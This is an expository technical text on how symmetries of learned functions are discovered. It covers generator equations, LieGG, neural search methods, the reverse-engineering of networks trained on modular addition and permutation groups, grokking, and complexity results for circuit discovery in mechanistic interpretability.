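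Random sampling can't find most continuous symmetries. Suppose a function on three-dimensional space depends only on a point's height and its distance from a vertical axis. Rotating space about that axis leaves the function unchanged, but a random rotation has a vertical axis with probability zero. The index in the theorem is infinite in this case. Soleymani and colleagues prove their discovery result only for finite groups and leave continuous ones to future work.

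Continuous symmetries have an advantage over reorderings and bit flips because one can approach them in small steps. Given a square matrix A, each step moves an input x by a small multiple of Ax. Repeating the step carries x along a curve, and the movements along these curves form a continuous group of transformations. The matrix A is called an infinitesimal generator of the group.

The function stays constant along these curves exactly when it has zero slope in the direction Ax at every point. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes of f along the coordinate axes, so the condition is

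∇f(x)·Ax = 0 for every x.

The equation is linear in the entries of A, even if f is complicated. Each input gives one linear equation, so the learner can solve for all the generators at once instead of testing candidates one by one.

Take f(x, y) = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y), and let A have rows (a, b) and (c, d). Then A moves the point (x, y) in the direction (ax + by, cx + dy), and the condition becomes

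ax² + (b + c)xy + dy² = 0.

The point (1, 0) gives a = 0, the point (0, 1) gives d = 0, and the point (1, 1) then gives c = −b. The only solutions are multiples of the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix moves each point at right angles to the line from the origin to that point, which is a rotation.

The same calculation for x² + 4y² gives a matrix A with rows (0, −4) and (1, 0), which moves points around an ellipse. A search restricted to rotations would miss this symmetry. For x² + y⁴, the only solution is A = 0, so the function has no continuous linear symmetry. It does have mirror symmetries, since changing the sign of x or y doesn't affect it, but a series of small steps can't produce them.

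With 100 inputs, A has 10,000 unknown entries, and an ordinary computer can solve a linear system of that size. In general, no comparable set of equations narrows down the possible reorderings of 100 inputs.

### Reading generators from a trained network

Anyone who has a trained network can calculate its gradient at any input. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) uses these gradients to extract the symmetries a network has learned. It builds a matrix with one row for each data point and one column for each entry of A. Multiplying this matrix by the vector of A's entries gives the left-hand side of every equation. For x² + y², the row for the point (x, y) is proportional to (x², xy, xy, y²).

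A trained network is rarely exactly symmetric, so these equations usually have no exact solution other than zero. The method uses the singular value decomposition to rank possible matrices A by how nearly they satisfy all the equations. Each matrix's singular value measures how much the network's output changes along that direction. A value near zero indicates a symmetry that the network has learned well.

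In a first test, Moskalev and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a function of two five-dimensional vectors that depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. The method recovered the rotations of five-dimensional space, even when the network was trained on few examples. With more training data, the network's output changed less under those rotations.

Images required a stronger assumption. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so a general matrix would have 614,656 unknown entries. Moskalev and colleagues considered only transformations that move pixel positions by a 2 × 2 matrix, which leaves four unknowns and covers rotation, stretching and shearing. They smoothed the images first, because a grid of pixels has no well-defined slope.

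For networks trained on rotated handwritten digits, the method found approximate rotations. The symmetry of a two-layer network also included some scaling and shearing, while that of a six-layer network with four times as many parameters was closer to a pure rotation. Across networks with 40,000 to 200,000 parameters, the more accurate ones tended to change less under their best symmetry, with a moderate correlation of −0.49 between the amount of change and accuracy. Some equally accurate networks had learned noticeably different symmetries.

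The linear equations don't remove the difficulty of learning the function. For example, the gradient of the cosine neuron always points along the secret direction w or directly against it, so a single nonzero gradient is enough to find w and every shift symmetry. But a learner with slightly noisy random examples doesn't have that gradient, and estimating it would require solving the lattice problem that makes w hard to find.

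In *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery*, Karjol, Laxmi and Prathosh (2026) tested the two stages separately. They divided functions on a sphere in five dimensions into nine classes by their rotational symmetries, from none to all rotations. When they used each function's exact coefficients, solving the linear equations gave the right symmetries in all nine classes. Errors therefore came from estimating the coefficients from a finite sample.

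To improve the estimates, they trained a network on 40,005 functions and tested it on 2,016 new ones. When each function had only a few sample points, the network found the number of independent symmetries much more reliably than methods that fitted each function separately. This advantage depends on the new functions resembling the training functions. In a second problem, where the reference group was the area-preserving transformations of the plane, ordinary least squares worked well enough that no trained network was needed.

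### Mirror symmetries and the covariance matrix

Statistics of the data can sometimes reveal mirror symmetries, which methods based on small steps can't find. Hagemeyer's reduction from graph automorphism shows that finding linear symmetries of a distribution can be hard in the worst case. Hagemeyer also describes an easier case, where the symmetries preserve lengths and the data have a different variance along each principal direction. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction.

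A symmetry A of the distribution can't change the covariance matrix. Since A also preserves lengths, this means that AΣ = ΣA. If v is a principal direction with variance λ, then

Σ(Av) = A(Σv) = λ(Av),

so the data have variance λ along Av too. No other direction has that variance, so Av must lie along v, and since A preserves lengths it can only be v or −v. Every such symmetry therefore reverses some of the principal directions and leaves the others alone. The assumption excludes most rotations. A distribution with a third-of-a-turn symmetry, for example, has equal variance in every direction of the plane of rotation.

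With d principal directions, there are still 2ᵈ ways to choose which ones to reverse, and the covariance matrix can't distinguish among them. But a symmetry can reverse a direction only if the data's average along it is zero, so Hagemeyer ranks the directions by how close their averages are to zero, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose three directions have averages of 0.5, 0.005 and 0.02 standard deviations. Starting with the smallest average, the method tries reversing only the second direction, then the second and third, and finally all three. It compares each transformed sample with the original and chooses the closest match. With 100 directions, this takes 100 comparisons instead of about 10³⁰. A faster version skips the comparisons and reverses every direction whose average is below a cut-off. For 10,000 data points, the cut-off is about 0.03 standard deviations, so it would reverse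 the second and third directions.

The averages converge to their true values as the sample grows, and Hagemeyer proves that a suitable cut-off then identifies every direction whose true average is zero. This identifies the symmetry if there is only one and no other direction has a zero average by coincidence. If there are several symmetries, the averages may not be enough to identify them. For example, in three dimensions, all three averages are zero if reversing any two directions is a symmetry, even if reversing all three is not. Hagemeyer gives a recursive procedure for this case, but each step halves the data, so finding a large group takes an enormous sample.

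Different variances don't guarantee an efficient method. Take examples of a parity with noisy labels, write all the bits as ±1, and treat the label as one more coordinate. Then multiply each coordinate by a different positive constant. If at least two positions are secret, the coordinates have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and all have different variances, so Hagemeyer's assumptions hold. The symmetries are the sign changes that flip an even number of coordinates among the secret positions and the label. A generating set for them would reveal the secret, so finding one is as hard as learning parity with noise.

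### Neural methods and the symmetries they allow

Many other methods train a neural network to find the symmetry, either alone or together with the function. Soleymani and colleagues observe that these methods often work well in experiments but typically have no guarantees about how much data or time they need. Each method also searches only a particular family of candidates.

Karjol, Kashyap and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Discovering Discrete Symmetries*, look for symmetries that reorder the inputs. They cite Ensign and colleagues for the claim that searching all groups of reorderings is intractable, and consider only three types. Some unknown subset of the inputs may be reordered in any way, only rotated around a ring, or both rotated and reflected. For 20 inputs, this still leaves about three million candidates.

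The network represents all three types with one design. For a ring of three different numbers (a, b, c), it forms the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a) and ignores the order in which the pairs are listed. Rotating the ring only reorders the pairs, so the output stays the same. A mirror image reverses each pair, so the network can give it a different output. To allow mirror images as symmetries, the design also includes the reversed pairs. An outer search decides which inputs and pairs to use, favouring choices that have done well so far, while gradient descent trains the rest of the network.

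*Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (Karjol, Shubham and Prathosh, 2026) assumes that the symmetry is a single continuous rotation. In an even number of dimensions, any such rotation turns several separate planes at fixed relative speeds. The network learns how to orient these planes and describes the function by its frequencies with respect to the angle in each plane.

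For example, cos(2θ₁ − θ₂) doesn't change if the first plane turns at speed 1 and the second at speed 2, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. In general, a function with this kind of symmetry can contain a frequency only if the frequency's components, each multiplied by the corresponding speed, add up to zero. This is the continuous counterpart of the Fourier rule for bit flips.

During training, the method penalises frequencies that break this rule. The finished network may be nearly symmetric because of the penalty, even if the task is not. Comparing its error on fresh data with that of an unpenalised network would help show whether the task itself is symmetric. Karjol and colleagues tested the method on problems including a double pendulum and identifying particle jets produced by top quarks, and report that the frequencies reliably revealed the symmetry.

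Other methods start with more information. *Learning Lie Group Symmetry Transformations with Neural Networks* (2023) uses data points and transformed versions of them. The user supplies a list of possible generators, and the network learns how to combine them, so it can't find a symmetry outside that list. *Learning Lie Group Generators from Trajectories* (2025) recovers the generator of a continuous motion in a known group from a sequence of positions along it. The method worked for rotations and rigid motions, and with moderate noise it still identified the right type of motion among area-preserving transformations of the plane. Both problems are easier than finding a symmetry from labelled examples, because the data already show the transformation's effect.

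LieGAN, a 2023 method, learns generators by training them to make transformed data indistinguishable from real data. It doesn't need matched pairs of points, but it still searches for one fixed set of generators that works everywhere. Some newer methods let the direction of motion vary from point to point. This allows many more candidates, too many for the symmetries of a single smooth function to be informative. If a function has n inputs and one output, then wherever its gradient isn't zero, there are n − 1 independent directions in which the output doesn't change to first order. Following these directions keeps the output constant, so every such function has symmetries of this kind. Karjol and colleagues therefore search for directions that leave several outputs unchanged at once.

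## Reverse-engineering networks trained on group operations

Researchers have recovered whole algorithms from the weights of small networks trained to multiply the elements of a finite group. The network receives two elements, a and b, and must output their product ab, which means applying b and then a. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the task as completing a multiplication table. For S₅, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects, the table has 14,400 entries. In that paper the network trains on 40% of them, and the other 8,640 are used to test whether it has learned the rule.

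Addition modulo 113 is a task of the same kind. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group in which each number can be read as a shift around a ring of 113 places, and adding two numbers combines their shifts.

This task has symmetries in the sense used so far, because adding k to the first number and subtracting k from the second leaves the sum unchanged. If the candidates are all 113² ways of shifting the two numbers, 113 of them are symmetries, so the index is 113. Two pairs have the same sum exactly when one of these symmetries maps one pair to the other, so a learner who knew the symmetries would need only 113 labels, one for each orbit, instead of 12,769.

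Networks trained on such tables often show grokking. They memorise the training entries early, fail on the held-out entries for a long time, and then suddenly get them right.

### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The transformer turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the sum.

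Modulo 7, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. To add 5 and 4, the network would add 257.1° and 205.7° to get 462.9°. That is 102.9° past a full turn, which is the angle for 2. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and it combines them with identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

It then gives each candidate answer c a score, the cosine of the difference between the total angle and the angle for c. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The network can also run the same calculation at a higher frequency k, where each step is k times as large, and add up the scores. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

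| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these give the right answer a total of 5 and every wrong answer less than 2.6.

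The scores depend only on a + b − c, so adding k to one input and subtracting it from the other doesn't change them. As with bit flips, the symmetry limits which waves the function can contain. Here, it allows only waves with the same frequency in both inputs.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas that the account predicts. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Substituting those formulas for the neurons raised the loss (the error that training reduces) by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

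Other networks solve the same task somewhat differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that simple networks with one hidden layer used every distinct frequency available (about half as many as there are numbers), while transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings could also produce a different mechanism.

### Matrices in place of angles

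Adding angles gives the same result in either order, but composing permutations may not, so angles alone can't represent S₅. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use matrices instead. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Rotation by an angle can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix, so the method for modular addition is a special case.

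Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by ρ(c⁻¹) and use the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, as the score.

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when c = ab.

For reorderings, the score of c is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same position, because the 5 × 5 matrix that carries out a reordering has a 1 on its diagonal for each object that stays in place. The right answer scores 5, and a wrong one scores at most 3, because any two distinct reorderings differ on at least two objects.

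A network can use slightly smaller 4 × 4 matrices, known as the standard representation. Reordering five coordinates never changes their sum, so the direction in which all five are equal can be removed, which lowers every trace by 1. The sign representation is a single number, +1 for reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

The S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely relied almost entirely on these two representations. The tables that encode its inputs used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, which matches the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus one for the sign. The predicted traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the remaining variation didn't increase the loss.

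The evidence for the multiplication step was less direct. Only about 11% of the variation in the main group of neurons corresponded to ρ(ab). But the network depended on that part. Removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four random starts for each. The representations a network learned, and their number, varied with the random start. Knowing the group therefore narrows down the representations a network might have learned but doesn't determine them.

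### Elimination in place of multiplication

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S₅ and S₆ but found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, apart from the 1×1 matrices of the sign representation. They concluded instead that each neuron helps to rule out wrong answers.

One neuron in their explanation tests whether ab moves the object in position 5 to position 1. Suppose b moves that object to position i, and a moves whatever is in position j to position 1. The object then ends up in position 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron receives 2i − 6 from b and 6 − 2j from a, so its output is

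ReLU(2i − 2j).

If i = 4 and j = 2, the output is 4. The object therefore cannot have ended up in position 1, and the network lowers the scores of the 24 reorderings that would put it there. The output is 0 both when i = j and when i is smaller than j, but a neuron with the signs reversed can detect the cases where i is smaller. Similar neurons cover the other 24 combinations of starting and final positions.

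Those 24 reorderings form a coset, the set we get by multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element. The subgroup here consists of the reorderings that leave position 5 unchanged. Applying any of them before b doesn't change the value the neuron receives from b, so the subgroup is the invariance group of that value, with S₅ acting on itself as the reference group.

Stander and colleagues were thus solving a small symmetry discovery problem for each neuron. They tried every subgroup, 156 for S₅ and 1,455 for S₆, and chose the one whose cosets best explained the neuron's values. In 228 trained networks, this worked for more than 99% of the neurons, and most of those had almost constant values within each coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. This search is possible only for small groups, because larger ones can have too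 many subgroups to list.

The two accounts are hard to distinguish using only the network's scores. The number of cosets of this kind that contain both ab and c equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same position, and the trace equals this number too. Scores that follow the trace therefore don't show that the network has multiplied any matrices.

### An account that gives guarantees

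Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. In the example, the values for the five positions were −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The coset account doesn't require other neurons to use the same five values, but in many of the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, the neurons that work together do share them, up to scale.

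These values also connect the cosets to the matrices. The 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each value is the position of one of those points along a direction shared by all the neurons in the circuit.

Because the 25 neurons share values, together they can distinguish the correct answer from every wrong one, even without the copies that have reversed signs. Suppose each neuron subtracts its output from the scores of the answers that it rules out. The total subtracted from a candidate c is twice the total distance that the reordering a⁻¹cb⁻¹ moves objects towards lower positions. If c = ab, nothing moves, so c loses nothing. Any other reordering moves at least one object to a lower position, so every wrong answer loses at least 2, whatever a and b are.

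Because the scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, the network is equivariant in both inputs. If we replace a by ga, gc gets the score that c had. The gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score is therefore the same for all 14,400 inputs.

This account also explains why, in Chughtai and colleagues' results, networks learn the standard representation of S₅ much more often than its product with the sign representation, which is also 4 × 4. The smallest set of points that the product's matrices permute has ten members instead of five, so a full circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

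Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by changing parts of the network and checking the effect. For example, replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, as they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53 and got effects in the same direction. But those networks can't be using the coset method, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has no subgroups apart from itself and the identity. Although the interventions could have exposed a wrong explanation, their results were only weak evidence for the coset account.

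Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a guarantee of the network's accuracy:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network.
2. Calculate the gap between the copy's score for the right answer and its best wrong score. Because of the symmetry, one input is enough.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the copy's.
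4. Count the inputs for which the gap is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the copy it gives differs too much from the real network and few inputs or none pass the last step. Running the network on every input would also establish its accuracy, so the explanation is useful only if it gives the guarantee faster. For a group with N elements, this method takes time proportional to N², compared with N³ for checking every input.

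Wu and colleagues tried the method on 100 networks trained on S₅. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. The average guarantee was 51.0%, because most networks got either nearly 100% or 0%. Computing the guarantee took 0.61 seconds on average, compared with 2.01 seconds for checking every input. A similar method based on the coset account alone guaranteed 0% for every network.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found that many didn't fit the explanation. In some, the neurons didn't share one direction, and in others some of the required pairs of points were missing. Without the 38 networks known not to fit, the average guarantee rises to 82.3%. But they found these mismatches by investigating failures, so 45 out of 100 is the fairer measure of how often the explanation succeeded.

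The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because the method assumes the worst about anything an explanation doesn't specify. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A low guarantee may only mean that nobody has found a good enough proof, although a high one is strong evidence that an explanation is right.

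### When the symmetry appears during training

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that networks generalise when they acquire the task's symmetries. They divide training into three stages:

- **Memorisation.** The network fits the training examples.
- **Symmetry acquisition.** Its predictions become consistent with the symmetries, and its accuracy on unseen examples rises to 100%.
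- **Geometric organisation.** Its internal representation of the inputs settles into a simple shape, such as a circle for modular addition.

To track the second stage, they measured how much the network's predicted probabilities differed between inputs that must have the same answer. For addition, they used two rules, x + y = y + x and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). The first rule means that (x, y) and (y, x) have the same sum, and the second means that (x + y, z) and (x, y + z) have the same sum. Both rules are instances of the symmetry that adds k to one number and subtracts it from the other, with k = y − x for the first rule and k = y for the second.

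Hwang and Park trained 20 networks on each of several tasks, including six kinds of modular arithmetic, distances in graphs, and comparisons such as who is older. In each task, networks with violations below a certain level reached perfect accuracy and the others didn't, although the boundary wasn't completely sharp. For graphs and comparisons, the "symmetries" are consistency rules, such as that if A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C. These rules relate several answers to one another, so they aren't symmetries in the sense used here.

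For modular addition, some link between symmetry and accuracy is unavoidable. The networks trained on 30% of the table, or about 34 pairs for each possible sum. A network that has memorised those pairs and gives the same answer to all pairs with equal sums must be right on the whole table. Conversely, a network that is confidently right everywhere doesn't violate the symmetry. Acquiring the full symmetry and solving the task are then the same event, as they are for parity, so the fact that they happen together doesn't show that one causes the other. The first rule alone would determine the answers to only about 30% of the unseen pairs, the ones whose reversed versions were in the training data.

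Hwang and Park also added a penalty during training for violating the symmetries. With it, networks reached perfect accuracy sooner, and it helped more than penalties that encouraged simpler internal shapes. In one setting, it cut training time by up to a factor of 100. This is better evidence that symmetry matters, but the penalty gives the network information that it would otherwise have to find, so the result doesn't establish how a network generalises without that help.

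Hwang and Park disagree with Nanda and colleagues about weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Hwang and Park's two-layer network reached perfect accuracy without weight decay, but it had no attention and trained on 80% of the table instead of 30%. Nanda and colleagues had also found that the delay before generalising disappears when there is enough training data, so the two results may not conflict.

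The two teams also describe the order of events differently. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, memorisation lasted for about 1,400 passes through the data. The rotation mechanism then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy rose only in the last phase, as the network discarded its memorised answers. Part of the network can therefore respect the symmetry before its predictions do. Hwang and Park measured the predictions, so their method could miss such a mechanism until the memorised answers stopped interfering.

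### What the researchers knew beforehand

These researchers all chose the group themselves, so they didn't have to discover it. Nanda and colleagues looked for waves suited to modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues started from the known representations of each group, and Stander and colleagues from a complete list of subgroups. Wu and colleagues' proof method takes the group as an input, and Hwang and Park wrote down the symmetries of each task before measuring them.

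Stander and colleagues list other advantages they wouldn't have with a real-world model. They could run the network on every possible input, the network was small, and mathematicians had already studied the task thoroughly. They still found the work difficult. Two teams that knew the group and studied the same kind of network also disagreed about its algorithm.

Multiplication modulo 7 illustrates how much can depend on knowing the right group. In the usual labels, no shift of the inputs leaves every product unchanged. But each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7, so we can relabel it by its exponent:

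| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 becomes addition modulo 6. For example, 4 and 5 have exponents 4 and 5, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with exponent 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7. A network could therefore multiply by rotating in steps of 60° if it arranged the numbers around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5.

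In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found this arrangement in a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in the usual order of the numbers and concluded that networks need all frequencies for multiplication. In that order, no frequency stood out, and none of the 512 neurons followed just one. After Nguyen relabelled each number by its exponent as a power of 3, four frequencies stood out and 496 of the neurons each followed a single frequency. The algorithm had looked complicated because the earlier analyses assumed the wrong group. About 80% of the networks from repeated training runs used this mechanism.

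Finding the exponents modulo 7 or 113 is trivial, since one can list the powers of 3. For very large numbers, finding an exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers rely on being hard for ordinary computers, though quantum period finding would solve it. A computer can multiply two numbers modulo a 2,048-bit prime almost instantly, but if the prime is well chosen, no known classical method can find the exponents in a reasonable time. An analyst who knows that the operation is multiplication can still write down its symmetries, because multiplying one input by k and dividing the other by k preserves the product. But she can't convert the labels into the ones that turn multiplication into addition.

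This large case is only an illustration, because nobody could train a network on a multiplication table of that size. The table for a prime p has about p² entries, while listing all the powers takes only about p steps, so anyone who can go through the whole table can find the relabelling with much less work than that.

The same is true of S₅. Suppose an analyst had its complete table with the labels scrambled and didn't know which group it came from. Two well-chosen reorderings generate all 120 in the group. To test whether the table is that of S₅, she would only have to match those two with each of the 14,400 pairs of scrambled labels and check whether the rest of the table agrees.

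## What the hardness results imply for mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its answers. The researchers who reverse-engineered the group-operation networks already knew the group. Nobody has a comparable list of symmetries for a language model, and the hardness results give some reason to doubt that a general method could produce one.

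### The pessimistic argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Explanations often say what a network ignores. "It recognises a face anywhere in the picture" means that shifting the picture doesn't change the output. "The loan decision depends only on income and debt" means that changing any other input doesn't.
2. Each of these statements claims that some transformation is a symmetry.
3. Deciding whether such a claim holds for every input is coNP-hard, even if it concerns one input of a small ReLU network.
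4. A method that could take any network and efficiently report what it ignores would therefore decide satisfiability. If P ≠ NP, there is no such method.

Ensign and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own NP-hardness results.

The argument is valid, but it only rules out methods that are both fast and correct on every network, and it only applies to claims that cover every input. An interpretability researcher may not need all of these guarantees.

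### Finding the part that does the work

Many explanations identify a part of the network that produces some behaviour, implying that the rest doesn't matter. Researchers usually call this part a circuit, but "subnetwork" avoids confusion with logic circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find various kinds of subnetwork in a multi-layer perceptron, a network in which each layer of neurons feeds the next.

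A subnetwork is sufficient for an input x if it still gives the full network's output on x after we remove all the other neurons. The basic problem is to find a sufficient subnetwork with at most u neurons or determine that none exists. Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a subnetwork exists is NP-complete.

Finding the smallest subnetwork that preserves an output is hard because different neurons can activate some of the same neurons. Suppose the output is 1 only if neurons P, Q and R are all active. On input x, neuron A activates all three, while B activates only P, C only Q, and D only R. We can keep the output at 1 with either A alone or B, C and D together, so the smallest subnetwork uses A. In a network with thousands of neurons and overlapping connections, choosing the fewest neurons that activate everything necessary is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Checking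 whether a proposed subnetwork preserves the output takes only one run on x.

The problem is harder if the subnetwork has to match the full network on every input. It then has the form "there is a subnetwork that, for all inputs, matches the full network", and Adolfi and colleagues show that it is among the hardest problems in Sigma-2. Xu's collapse theorem doesn't apply, because sufficient subnetworks don't form a group. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap between the one-input and all-input problems partly explains "interpretability illusions", where a subnetwork matches the model on the researchers' test data but not on other inputs.

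The problem stays hard even if a slightly larger subnetwork is acceptable. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a subnetwork within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of method that are allowed to fail or run slowly occasionally. The problem is also hard for shallow networks.

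However, these results concern the size of the subnetwork and the reliability of the method. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximation in the network's output to future work, so a subnetwork whose output is close to the original network's might be easier to find. Showing that no efficient method can get within every chosen percentage of the smallest size also doesn't by itself rule out one that guarantees a subnetwork at most twice that size.

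### Questions with efficient answers

The problem becomes easy if we drop the size limit and ask only for a sufficient subnetwork together with one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient. Adolfi and colleagues call such a subnetwork quasi-minimal.

One way to find it is to list the neurons in any order and remove them from the top. The output is right when we have removed none and, unless the behaviour needs no neurons, wrong when we have removed them all. So at some point in between, removing one more neuron turns a right output into a wrong one. We can find such a point by binary search, which takes about 20 runs for a million neurons.

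In the example, if the list starts with A and then B, this method removes A, after which the output depends on B. It returns a subnetwork that contains B, C and D, although A alone would have been enough. Removing neurons one by one can also go wrong when two neurons cancel each other out, since removing either changes the output but removing both does not.

ACDC, an automated method from 2023, goes through components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because it runs in polynomial time, it probably can't solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal subnetworks. This would explain why its results can be useful even though they contain unnecessary parts and vary from task to task.

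Another of their problems, which is close to symmetry checking, is to decide whether the output on x stays the same whichever k neurons we remove from a given set. This is coNP-complete in general, but for a set of 20 neurons there are only about a million combinations to try. The time grows exponentially with the size of the set, not the size of the network.

### Whether trained networks are easier

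Training may rarely produce the networks that are hard to explain. Vaintrob argues that gradient descent builds solutions from pieces that each reduce the error, which supports this view because a researcher may also be able to find those pieces one at a time.

*MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that removes connections from a network while preserving a chosen behaviour. A single trained program found subnetworks for twelve behaviours and worked on behaviours outside its training, without a new search for each one. This suggests that the subnetworks have regularities that a search can exploit. The result doesn't show that the subnetworks are the smallest possible or work on every input, so it is consistent with the hardness theorems.

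But *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding that one established method returns markedly different subnetworks when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks could have structure that makes these problems easier, but say the evidence so far is against it.

Unstable results can have causes other than computational hardness. In the example above, A alone is sufficient, and so are B, C and D together, so two searches could return different subnetworks and both be right. The results could also vary because each search uses a limited set of prompts. None of these findings is a theorem about the networks that training typically produces.

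Researchers can also restrict the question to part of the input space. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to find subnetworks that provably match the model throughout a specified continuous region of inputs. This guarantee is stronger than agreement on a sample, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the region.

### What the network adds to the data

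Someone with a trained network can run it on any input and inspect its neurons, which someone with only the training data cannot do. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies how much this access helps. Distillation here means finding a simpler model that gives the same output as a complicated one on nearly all inputs from some distribution.

Suppose a network has learned a function that depends on only k of its d input bits. Researchers conjecture that finding those bits and tabulating the function's values on them takes at least about dᵏ steps from noisy examples alone. With access to the network, locating the bits takes about k·log d evaluations, and checking for missed bits and filling in the table takes a few times 2ᵏ more. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the total is a few thousand evaluations, compared with a conjectured 10³⁰ steps from examples.

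To find one relevant bit, the analyst starts with two inputs that give different outputs. She changes half of the differing bits in one input to match the other, which produces a third input between them. She then keeps the third input and whichever original input gives a different output from it, and repeats until the two inputs differ in a single bit. With 1,000 bits, this takes about ten evaluations. To find more relevant bits, she looks for two inputs that agree on all those found so far but still give different outputs, and repeats the search until she stops finding such pairs.

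Determining which bits a network ignores is coNP-hard in general, but this method does it quickly here because the analyst knows that only a few bits matter. In the AND construction with a 50-variable formula, up to 51 bits can matter, and 2⁵¹ evaluations are no better than trying every assignment. So the pessimistic argument applies to a network that may depend on all its inputs in a complicated way, but not to one known to depend on only ten.

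Suppose a network computes a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about individual input bits. Finding the tree is still NP-hard for an analyst who can only run the network. Boix-Adserà proves that finding it takes polynomial time for uniformly random inputs if the network also represents the tree's intermediate steps in a simple way.

For example, a tree might first check x₃ and, if it is 1, check x₇. One of its intermediate steps is "x₃ = 1 and x₇ = 0". The theorem assumes that for every such step, some weighted sum of the neurons' activations is 1 when the step's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The analyst can test for a step by fitting a weighted sum to it. She can therefore build up each path one condition at a time, and with 100 input bits she has at most 200 conditions to try each time.

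Boix-Adserà also extracted decision trees in practice from deep networks trained to learn them. But for inputs that aren't uniformly random, the proven running time grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, and many networks learn functions that no small decision tree can represent.

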